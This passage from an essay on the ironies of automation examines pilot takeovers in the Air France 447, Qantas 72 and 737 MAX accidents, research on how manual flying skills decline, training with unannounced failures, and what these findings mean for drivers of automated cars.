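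An Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the aircraft's computers compare the three speeds and discard one if it differs too much from the other two. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers cannot determine which is correct, and the autopilot disconnects.

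If the three probes give 272, 270 and 97 knots, the computers can safely drop the 97. But if ice blocks two probes and the readings are 272, 97 and 95, the odd one out is correct. Dropping the reading that disagrees works only when sensors fail independently, and a cloud of ice crystals can block all three probes within seconds. The A330's flight control computers therefore also check whether the measured speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

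Disconnecting is usually safer than carrying on with bad data, which is what the autothrottle of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 did. The BEA warns that if two speed readings agree but are wrong, an autopilot using them could move the controls in ways that do not suit the aircraft's real speed. But when the autopilot disconnects, the pilots take over without the reading they most need, because the same fault has affected their displays.

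### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. A few hours later it was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, near the top of a cloud layer. The captain left two copilots in the cockpit and went to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat was the pilot flying. The times below are in UTC.

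| Time | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 s | Ice has blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnects with an alarm, and the pilot flying takes control |
| 02:10:10 | 5 s | A stall warning sounds for about a second |
| 02:10:16 | 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. The nose is rising towards 11 degrees |
| 02:10:36 | 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing |
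| 02:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 02:11:06 | About 1 min | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
| 02:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 02:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

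When the computers rejected the airspeeds, they also changed the control law, the set of rules that turns movements of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the control surfaces. Under the normal law, an A330 will not stall however far back the pilot pulls the stick. The alternate law that replaced it lacked this protection and changed how the aircraft responded when the pilot rolled it.

The aircraft rolled about eight degrees to the right in the first two seconds. The pilot flying corrected with large stick movements, almost from one limit to the other, which kept the aircraft rocking. He also pulled back, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

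At that height, a fast climb slows the aircraft, because the engines have little thrust to spare in thin air and most of the energy must come from the aircraft's motion. If thrust only balances drag, a climb through height *h* reduces the speed from *v* to √(*v*² − 2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The BEA gives the true airspeed of an A330 at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 as 461 knots (237 m/s). Climbing 3,000 feet (914 metres) would therefore reduce it to about 380 knots. At this lower speed and in the thinner air, the wings would produce about 40% less lift at the same angle. To hold the aircraft up, they would have to meet the air at a steeper angle, closer to a stall.

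The automation had also left the engines with too little thrust for level flight. Just before the failure, it had reduced thrust to slow the aircraft slightly for turbulence. When the autothrust disconnected, the engines stayed fixed at 84% of their rated fan speed, but level flight needed about 95%. The crew changed the thrust setting 18 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already climbing at 6,000 feet per minute.

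Pushing the nose down would have restored the airflow over the wings. The crew never did this firmly enough, and the BEA concluded that none of them recognised the stall. At one point the pilot flying said he had the impression that they were going fast, and he reduced the thrust to idle. Some of his actions suited an aircraft flying too fast, and others suited an aircraft about to stall.

### What Bainbridge's argument explains

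The control inputs of the pilot flying closely fit Bainbridge's point about the size and timing of corrections. The BEA called his first nose-up input abrupt and excessive, and said the rocking was partly due to the time he needed to adapt to flying by hand at high altitude under an unfamiliar control law.

Neither copilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to deal with unreliable airspeed there, so this is not a case of an expert losing a skill. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew it was coming. They resemble Bainbridge's later generation of operators, who never did by hand the work they are supposed to take over. The pilot flying had basic flying experience, with 2,936 flying hours and a glider licence. But autopilots normally fly the cruise, so he had learned little there about handling the aircraft at that height.

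The captain's return illustrates her point that it takes time to build a picture of the process. He came in during the stall. The aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it, with its nose up and its engines close to full power, and he had not seen the climb or the loss of speed. His colleagues told him they had lost control and tried everything. He would have had to question them to work out what had happened, and the BEA thought the situation was too urgent for that.

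Bainbridge also distinguished processes that can be left alone for a while from those that fail within seconds. The BEA's simulation suggests that this aircraft could have been left nearly alone at first. In the simulation, which covered the 49 seconds after the disconnection, an aircraft without the pilot's inputs rolled slowly to the left but barely changed its pitch or altitude. The crew had to keep the wings level but otherwise had time to study the failure, until their first inputs created a situation that needed correcting at once.

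Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, and the autopilot did, with a loud alarm. But the alarm indicated only that the autopilot had disconnected, so the crew still had to find out why.

### Probes, displays and crew coordination

Several causes of the accident had little to do with how supervising automation affects people. The aviation industry knew that ice crystals could block Pitot probes. Air France had begun fitting a different model to its A330s and modified the first aircraft on 30 May, the day before this flight took off.

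The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they did not display this to the crew. The messages on the screens listed only consequences, such as the change of control law, and replaced one another quickly. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, vanished and reappeared several times. When it reappeared shortly before the long warning, it directed the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet per minute.

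Later, the stall warning gave the pilot flying the opposite of the feedback he needed. Whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, the computers ignored the sensors that measure the wings' angle to the air, which silenced the warning even though the aircraft was stalled. Lowering the nose could bring the readings back and set off the warning again. At least twice, the pilot responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

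The two copilots also coordinated poorly. The captain had left without clearly saying who was in charge, and his implied deputy, the pilot flying, was much less experienced than the other copilot. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, but did not give him a target pitch. Neither could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick, and neither said what he was trying to achieve. Shortly before the captain returned, the second copilot took over the controls, and the pilot flying took them back almost immediately without saying so.

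More practice at altitude might have prevented the first excessive climb. Even without that practice, a plain message about the airspeed might have prevented the confusion that followed. The report supports both possibilities but cannot show which would have been enough, because all these causes were present at once.

### Other crews with blocked probes

The BEA also examined 13 earlier incidents in which A330s or the similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and a stall warning sounded in nine cases. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits of speed and height. Apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

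These crews coped, but nothing in their accounts or the flight data showed any of them applying the official procedure, and four did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed. Most held the cruise attitude or descended a little. Some switched the autopilot back on, in two cases while it was using speeds that agreed with each other but were wrong. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, as the Air France crew may have done.

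Another A330, flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, came closer to an accident on 12 November 2003, when ice blocked at least two of its probes at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by eight degrees. Over the next four minutes, the crew moved the controls so violently that the load on the aircraft ranged from almost twice normal gravity to less than zero. But they pushed the nose down hard whenever they heard the stall warning, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

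The TAM crew handled the aircraft roughly, and their first reaction was much like the Air France pilot's. The main difference was that the TAM crew acted on the stall warning. So a bad first few seconds did not make the accident inevitable, and it is harder to explain why the Air France crew did not recover during the next minute.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex triggered by a sudden bang or jolt. The body tenses, the heart races, and the person may grab or pull something before thinking. Surprise occurs when events do not match what someone expected, even without a loud noise, and it lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits. The crews of flight 1951 and Asiana 214 were surprised when their speed fell too low, although nothing had startled them beforehand.

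Startle and surprise call for different remedies. A startled pilot mostly needs to do very little for a moment, which the BEA's simulation suggests the A330 would have allowed. A surprised pilot needs information, such as a display that names the fault, and enough experience of similar faults to recognise it.

The BEA mostly uses "startle effect" for both startle and surprise, but its analysis separates the first seconds from what followed. It found the pilot's initial sharp pull fairly easy to understand as a reaction to the alarm and the turbulence, but found it harder to explain why he kept the nose up. It suggested that he may have been concentrating on the roll, carrying out an earlier wish to climb above the cloud, or too overloaded to make sense of the instruments. A reflex is unlikely to last 40 seconds, so surprise, or the confusion it causes, probably explains more of the accident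 than startle does.

Simulators don't reproduce either state well if the pilots know what is coming. Each copilot had done an exercise on unreliable airspeed in the preceding months, but it produced none of the messages that appeared on their screens that night. The BEA recommended more training for such failures and noted that the usual exercises follow a script that trainees more or less know.

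### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, eight months before the Air France accident, another A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how one of the three units that supply flight data began sending brief false values. The autopilot soon disconnected, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes after the first bad data, the flight control computers acted on a false reading of the wings' angle to the air and pushed the nose down, and a second dive followed.

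The crew regained control of the aircraft and landed about an hour later at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. In this case the autopilot had disconnected as designed, but the computers between the pilots' sticks and the control surfaces were still using data from the faulty unit.

The Qantas crew had several advantages over the crew of Air France 447. The dive was unmistakable, and the instinctive response, pulling back, was the right one, whereas on Air France 447 it caused the stall. The autopilot had already been off for some time when the dive came, so the Qantas pilots did not have to take over and diagnose the upset at the same moment. The other two data units worked normally throughout, so correct readings were available in the cockpit. The dives happened at 12:40 in the afternoon (ATSB, 2009), while the Air France crew were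 flying through cloud at night.

Any of these differences could have mattered, and we can't tell from one flight which did. CAPA (2009), an aviation news and research company, reported that investigators at the ATSB had played down the links between the two events, and that Airbus was changing the software to prevent another such dive. That fix removes the need for a takeover, which is more dependable than relying on the next crew to do as well.

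### The pilots Boeing assumed

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 show what can happen when a manufacturer's safety case depends on pilots taking over. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The pilots of both were flying by hand when an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), repeatedly pushed the nose down, so they had to take back only one control from the automation.

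Boeing had added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles to the airflow. It moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, and relied on a single sensor at a time. In both accidents, false readings from that sensor indicated that the nose was much too high.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed they would readily notice the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column, and would follow a memorised procedure if necessary. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions, and Boeing relied on them when it rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as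 a "major" hazard, a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

The design left little room for a slow or partial response. MCAS could move the stabiliser for about ten seconds at a time. If the pilots countered it with the trim switches on their control wheels, it could start again five seconds after they stopped.

Boeing had tested how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but it had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause this movement in practice. The test pilots felt the force on the column, saw the nose drop and saw a wheel turning beside them. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake from take-off to warn of a stall, and it set off alerts that the speeds and altitudes shown on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. By the time MCAS activated, each crew was already dealing with what looked like several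 other problems.

Three crews are known to have faced this fault, including a different crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before. After MCAS had activated several times, that crew noticed the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew then flew on to their destination, adjusting the trim by hand. On the next flight, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes without switching off the electric trim, and then failed to counter it fully.

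The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but while the stabiliser was still forcing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. Judging by the data, the electric trim was on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS activated once more. Four months earlier, after the Lion Air accident, the FAA had ordered airlines to add details of this fault to the flight manual, including an instruction to leave the trim switched off. The Ethiopian pilots identified the right action, which the Air France crew had not done, but they still could not recover.

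The NTSB said that all three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded differently from how Boeing had assumed. It recommended that Boeing and other manufacturers reassess any design that relies on pilots responding immediately and correctly to a fault, taking into account every alert the fault could set off. If pilots might respond differently, the manufacturer should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and then require manufacturers to use them. It also asked the FAA to set standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first when many alerts go off at once.

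The BEA had identified a similar weakness seven years earlier. The safety case for losing airspeed readings assumed that the crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On Air France 447, the loss of control prevented the diagnosis, and the crew's confusion made their control worse. If each step failed independently once in 100 events, both would fail together once in 10,000. If the first failure always caused the second, both would fail once in 100. The probes and the pilots' responses were weaker safeguards than they appeared, because one event could defeat several probes or both of the crew's steps together.

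### How much accident reports can tell

Like the accidents that Strauch collected, these crashes leave out the takeovers that went well. The 13 earlier incidents with unreliable airspeed help correct this, but they have the opposite bias because the BEA chose incidents for which it could obtain crew reports and flight data. It left out several known events for lack of information.

Even if the 13 successes were a fair sample, they would not prove that the risk was small. If crews had a one in five chance of failing, 13 successes in a row would still occur about once in 18 tries. Two of the three MAX crews crashed. Three flights are far too few to give a reliable rate, but the contrast suggests that the chance of a failed takeover depends heavily on the fault.

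The broadest evidence on successful interventions comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of regulators, industry experts and researchers who advised the FAA. The group drew on accidents, incidents, observations of normal flights and interviews. It found that pilots reduce safety risks "on a frequent basis", that the aviation system is designed to rely on this, and that pilots successfully manage equipment malfunctions in normal operations. It also credited automation with much of the improvement in safety.

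The same report listed weaknesses in manual flying, including handling the aircraft after taking over from automatic control, recognising stalls and making appropriate control inputs. The group was particularly concerned about failures with no procedure, or with one that only partly fits. So its findings support a narrower version of Bainbridge's argument, in which pilots cope with most malfunctions but are weakest when a failure is unfamiliar and they must suddenly fly by hand.

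"Frequent" is not a rate, though, and the group found very few data sources that record pilots overcoming a problem, since most reporting systems collect things that went wrong. Without a count of successful interventions, nobody can calculate what share of interventions fail.

A record of safe outcomes can also hide a failure to follow procedure. Before 2009, crews had repeatedly lost their airspeed readings without serious consequences, and a written procedure existed. The BEA said that Airbus, Air France and the regulators took this to mean the risk was under control, and did not notice that crews were not using the procedure. Crews' reports were often too vague to show this, and investigators discovered it only later, from recorded flight data.

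## Keeping the skills a takeover needs

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot needs hand-eye skills to scan the instruments and move the controls to hold a speed, height and course. The pilot also needs cognitive skills to keep track of where the aircraft is, plan the next step and work out what has failed. Automation does much of both kinds of work, but people forget the two kinds of skills at different rates.

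Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published the classic study of this difference in 1971. They taught two groups of people to fly a simulator by instruments, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months without practice. Both groups had forgotten enough of the procedures to matter in real flying. Their control of the aircraft had slipped on only some measures, and never by enough to matter. Gawron's 2019 review of research on skill retention, *The Doing*, describes a 1960 report of a similar experiment by the same researchers. In that experiment, emergency procedures were among those that people forgot most, and the group with more training still did better after the gap.

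Gawron also describes a 1972 experiment by Sitterley and Berge in which people controlled a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit. Their manual control declined only moderately in the first three months without practice, but their memory for procedures was much worse after one month. Five practice runs restored their control of the craft. US rules for pilots reflect the same difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly alone in good visibility, but one who hasn't flown for six months may no longer fly by instruments.

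The people in these experiments had stopped practising altogether. An airline pilot flies every month, watches the automation work and lands the aircraft by hand, and the experiments don't show whether that is enough practice.

### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. All had once trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or flight director, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes. They flew to Memphis, an airport most of them had never used, with a copilot who followed instructions but gave no advice or warnings.

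To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a stored route with the autopilot, by hand with the flight director, and by hand without it. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. On the arrival, pilots missed 8% of their speed assignments with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director, and 15% by hand without it, but the differences were not statistically significant. The 23% came when pilots were hand-flying with the autothrottle on, and Casner and colleagues suspected that some of them misunderstood how it behaves without the autopilot.

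Pilots did worse when they had to abandon the landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director and two of 32 with it. These figures come from the paper's table; its text reverses the two conditions. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were mostly intact but a little rusty. That seems fair for the arrival and the approach but generous for the climb.

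The navigation test went much worse. Pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a paper chart, without the flight management computer and its map. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one of the 16 completed the flight without an error of this kind. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of the flight. To do that, Casner told the news service Inside Science, a pilot has to build a mental picture, rely on it, and update it.

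In the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures and then introduced three failures. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| | Altimeter lagging | Heading wrong | All airspeeds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
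| Strayed from altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but slower to respond usefully. With the lagging altimeter, all five pilots who didn't check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did check. When the airspeed readings were false, as on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

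Casner and colleagues also sampled the pilots' thoughts during normal flying, as Casner and Schooler had done in an earlier study. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers found no such link for hand-flying. They suggested that pilots who mentally follow the flight while the automation flies are practising, and that those who let their minds wander lose the skill.

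With only 16 pilots, the first correlation could plausibly be from 0.09 to 0.83, and the second from 0.42 to 0.91. The cause is also uncertain. The researchers measured mind wandering on one day in a simulator, not over a career, and a pilot who finds it hard to concentrate might both daydream and make errors without having lost any skill.

A bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it shows how badly these pilots did but not how much they had declined. Perhaps 15 of 16 pilots would have reached the stall warning in 1975 too, given a fault that corrupts every airspeed reading and a copilot told not to help. The best evidence that they lost skill is the contrast between the two kinds of skill in the same pilots, which matches what Mengelkoch and colleagues found.

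### Recent practice and precise control

Other researchers have found clearer signs of decline in hand-flying. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) compared airline pilots' manual flying with how much they had flown recently. They analysed the pilots' deviations from the flight path and the frequency of their control movements, which can reveal a change in technique before the aircraft goes visibly off course. Control technique was related to very recent flying. In earlier work by Ebbatson, flying in the few weeks before the test mattered more than total career hours.

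*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, while the first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. The airline rostered nearly all of them for the test, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Towards the end of a simulated night flight to Munich, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to follow the runway's radio guidance beam by hand.

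Seven of the 27 captains (26%) strayed further from the beam than their licence allows, compared with two of the 30 first officers (7%). The captains' overall error was more than twice as large, both sideways and vertically. But the captains were 20 years older and flew a simulator of a much heavier aircraft. Their latest training sessions had focused on decisions, while the first officers had been practising manual flying. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

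In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, made up of captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet type was the best predictor of precision, and long-haul pilots flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than years since flight school or total experience did.

The paper's subtitle names flight deck automation as the cause, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect, because long-haul pilots use automation for hours at a time and also make few flights. If every landing in the 2014 study had involved five minutes of hand-flying, the captains would have had 17 minutes of practice a month and the first officers 83. At that rate, a short-haul pilot with the same autopilot would get nearly five times as much practice by landing more often.

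### How far this conflicts with Bainbridge

Bainbridge held that manual skill fades without use, and that the size and timing of corrections suffer most. Casner and colleagues appear to contradict her, but their measure was so coarse that a pilot could overcorrect repeatedly within a band of 20 knots and 600 feet without registering an error. Ebbatson's analysis of control movements comes closest to testing her claim and supports it, as does the work on long-haul pilots. Together, the studies suggest that a well-trained pilot who rarely flies by hand becomes less precise but can still fly the aircraft.

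How much that imprecision matters depends on the situation. On a calm approach, it may mean an airspeed error of a few knots. The pilots in these studies were flying at low altitude, where they had all learned to fly by hand, and none had to control an aircraft that responded in unfamiliar ways while also working out why the autopilot had disconnected.

Her claim that people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use has held up better, and the navigation and fault tests fit it well. Training that restores only hand-eye skills would leave pilots with the weakness that Casner and colleagues found more serious.

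Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result depends on pilots having first mastered hand-flying, and that it may not hold if airlines and flight schools teach less of it. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found a less reassuring result: 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), reports average scores between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5, where the required standard was 4. Yet 80% of these pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

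### Flying by hand in service

One explanation for that mismatch is that most hand-flying is easier than it sounds. A pilot who follows the flight director moves the controls, but the computer still calculates where the aircraft should point. Casner and colleagues doubted that this kind of practice keeps the instrument scan sharp, and it also leaves navigation to the computer. To practise all the skills, a pilot would sometimes have to switch off the flight director too and work out the descent unaided.

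The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially an entire flight. It recommends practising with different combinations of the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director, including all three off. The captain should decide when this is sensible, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless an airline has scientific evidence for the number. That is reasonable, since none of the studies above established how much practice is enough, but it leaves airlines with no minimum to meet.

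Long-haul crews are the hardest to help this way. They include extra pilots who take turns at the controls, so some may go several flights without landing. The FAA asks airlines to give these pilots regular time flying by hand, in service and in the simulator. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggested letting long-haul pilots also fly short-haul routes, or move between the two more often.

European guidance is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", in service. The FAA had suggested extensive manual flying on normal flights, but EASA calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first. It also wants airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether manual flying makes their flights less precise.

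EASA has a point, because practice with passengers on board carries some risk. Hand flying also occupies one pilot almost completely, leaving the other with more to do in busy airspace. But the risk of practising on a clear day with a working autopilot in reserve has to be compared with the risk of a first attempt in cloud after the autopilot has failed. Neither agency gives figures for that comparison.

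### Simulators and following the automation

In a simulator, pilots can practise stalls and instrument failures that nobody would attempt with passengers aboard. A 2013 US rule required airlines to add several such exercises to their training by 2019, including recovering from a stall, flying a departure and an arrival by hand, and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

Practice does not always require elaborate equipment. Gawron describes a 1974 experiment in which people who had rehearsed with static displays showed no significant loss of skill in landing a simulated spacecraft after four months. Casner and colleagues thought that computer-based simulators could maintain navigation and diagnosis skills, which depend little on the feel of the controls.

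However, simulator sessions alone do not seem to keep hand-flying precise. The pilots Haslbeck and colleagues tested in 2014 all had four simulator events a year, yet a quarter of the captains strayed outside the limits. Their recent sessions had not concentrated on manual flying, so the result is better evidence of how airlines use simulator time than of what simulators can do. Sunjoo Advani, head of the firm International Development of Technology, says simulators are forgiving and do little to build confidence in real weather and traffic, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025).

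Active monitoring would demand less than either kind of flying practice. A pilot works out where the descent should begin without the computer, compares the two answers, and looks up each new course on the chart before the aircraft turns. This exercises the skills that the 747 pilots had trouble with, on every flight and without adding risk. The correlations with mind wandering suggest that it could work, but pilots who have stopped paying attention are the least likely to keep doing the calculations. Casner and colleagues called for a study of whether active monitoring preserves skill. They also questioned whether people can monitor much better than they do, given how hard it is to keep thinking about a system that seldom fails.

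### Training with unannounced failures

A pilot can practise an emergency many times and still handle it badly when it comes as a surprise. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release, describes a 2013 study in which Casner, Geven and Williams tested this with Boeing 747 pilots. They presented abnormal events as scripted in airline training, and again in less predictable circumstances, closer to those of a real flight. Pilots responded more slowly when the event was unexpected. The researchers concluded that skills learned in the standard exercises may not carry over well to real flights.

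The pilots therefore had the knowledge but couldn't readily use it without a prompt. In a scripted exercise, the instructor does the hardest part for the pilot by saying which fault to expect. The same problem may explain why, in the 2014 study, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the three failures no better than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggested that such practice covers only a few familiar faults.

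Annemarie Landman, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, led a trial of a possible remedy, published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, which handled differently from their own aircraft. Each practised 14 short runs with either an engine or a rudder failure. Ten pilots knew before each run what would fail, and repeated one kind of failure before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong in each new pair of runs. Their runs mixed the kinds of failure and varied the wind and the timing and side of the failure.

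The test combined both problems in a way that neither group had practised. One engine lost most of its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to realise that the controls would become too weak at low speed to hold the aircraft straight. They could then come in faster, or approach more steeply with less power. The pilots whose training was unpredictable had taken longer to identify failures during practice, but in the test they understood the situation better and performed better.

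Landman's team also gave both groups a surprise unrelated to their training, in which the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low. There was no significant difference between the groups on this test. The unpredictable practice therefore seems to have taught pilots to use one set of principles flexibly, without making them better at handling surprises in general. With only ten pilots in each group, the trial could have missed a modest general benefit. It also took place in a single session, so it did not test whether the advantage would last until the next training session.

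For an airline, surprise is useful when combined with the failures pilots most need to understand. An exercise on blocked speed sensors could begin without warning and use a different set of misleading alerts each time. The FAA already recommends mixing expected and unexpected exercises, because pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that these may not reveal their true skill. One example it gives is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. A drawback is that slower progress in practice can look like worse training, so an airline that judges its instructors by how smoothly sessions go would prefer the predictable method.

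### What airlines do in practice

The FAA's and EASA's recommendations on hand-flying in service are not binding, and evidence on how far airlines follow them is limited. For the 2016 audit, the Inspector General's staff visited nine randomly selected US airlines. Two of them discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew there. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed their data to see how much pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used it for 90% of flight time but said nobody had checked this across the industry.

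Training had similar gaps. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand, and only five of the 19 training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. One pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf said most switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The audit predates the 2019 training deadline and the 2022 guidance, so practice may have improved since.

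A more recent survey by Advani's firm covered just over 20 airlines around the world. Halldale reports that 30% of them admitted to knowing little about their pilots' proficiency in manual flying. All the European airlines said that their pilots practised it both in simulators and in service. That is hard to reconcile with EASA's description, from the same year, of European policies, which ranged from using full automation except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain height. Senior training staff answered the survey, and they may have described what their airlines permit more than what pilots do.

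Comments from the survey suggest that permission to hand-fly may not be enough. Some pilots avoided hand-flying because they feared an imprecise approach would show up in the airline's flight data, and less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones. EASA relies on the same kind of data to keep manual flying safe, so the monitoring may discourage the practice it is supposed to make possible unless the airline assures pilots that it will not hold small deviations against them.

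### Skill loss among drivers

Claims that automation makes people worse at driving rest mostly on analogy with pilots. The month-long studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers did not test how well people drove by hand before and afterwards. A month would probably have been too short to show a decline, since even the nine Volvo drivers who used Pilot Assist most averaged less than three hours with it.

Drivers in takeover experiments can be unsteady without having lost any skill. Drivers in the Leeds simulator were unsteady after taking over, but in one of the drives they had used the automation for only six minutes at a time, which is too short to forget how to steer. They had lost track of what the car and the road were doing, and a longer warning can help with that. A driver who had lost skill would also drive worse on a trip without any automation.

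Drivers may lose less skill than long-haul pilots, because a person who uses Level 2 on motorways still drives by hand in towns and car parks, often every day. But town driving gives little practice in judging gaps or braking at 120 km/h. If drivers resemble the 747 pilots, they will keep the ability to steer but lose some of the habit of predicting what other traffic will do. Even without automation, experience doesn't guarantee good driving. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in real cars by Duncan, Williams and Brown, who concluded that experienced motorists may no longer have skills they once mastered.

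To detect a loss of skill caused by automation, researchers would have to test people's manual driving before they get an automated car and again some years later, and compare them with similar drivers who never used one. Researchers would learn most from people who get such a car soon after passing their driving test, since these drivers may never have built up the skills the older pilots kept.

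## Deciding whether a person should be the backup

Designers who improve training, displays and warnings are assuming that a person will take over. They can also ask whether a person should have that job. The answer depends on how fast failures develop, whether the system can stop safely by itself, how often it would need a person, and whether that person can be kept ready. It makes sense to ask these questions in that order, because attentiveness doesn't help if failures develop too fast for anyone to respond.

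### Fast failures and safe stops

For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge trusted only a reliable automatic response. Her example was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, where a fault can occur without any earlier change in the readings. Even an operator who had been running the plant by hand could not have anticipated it, so more practice or attention would not help. For somewhat slower failures that still require more actions than a person has time for, she suggested automating some of the actions and leaving the rest to a highly practised operator.

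Road hazards are often visible long before they are urgent. The stopped Honda in San Antonio, for example, was in clear view for about 12 seconds. Drivers can use that time only if they are watching the road and expect to have to act. A Level 3 car lets its driver read a book, so it has to deal with such a hazard itself.

The best reason for keeping pilots in airliners is that an airliner cannot fall back on an automatic stop, as UN Regulation 157 requires of a Level 3 car. But this stop, called a minimum-risk manoeuvre, works only if the system detects that something is wrong. Neither Ford in the BlueCruise crashes would have begun one, because neither detected the stationary vehicle in time.

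### How often a rescue fails

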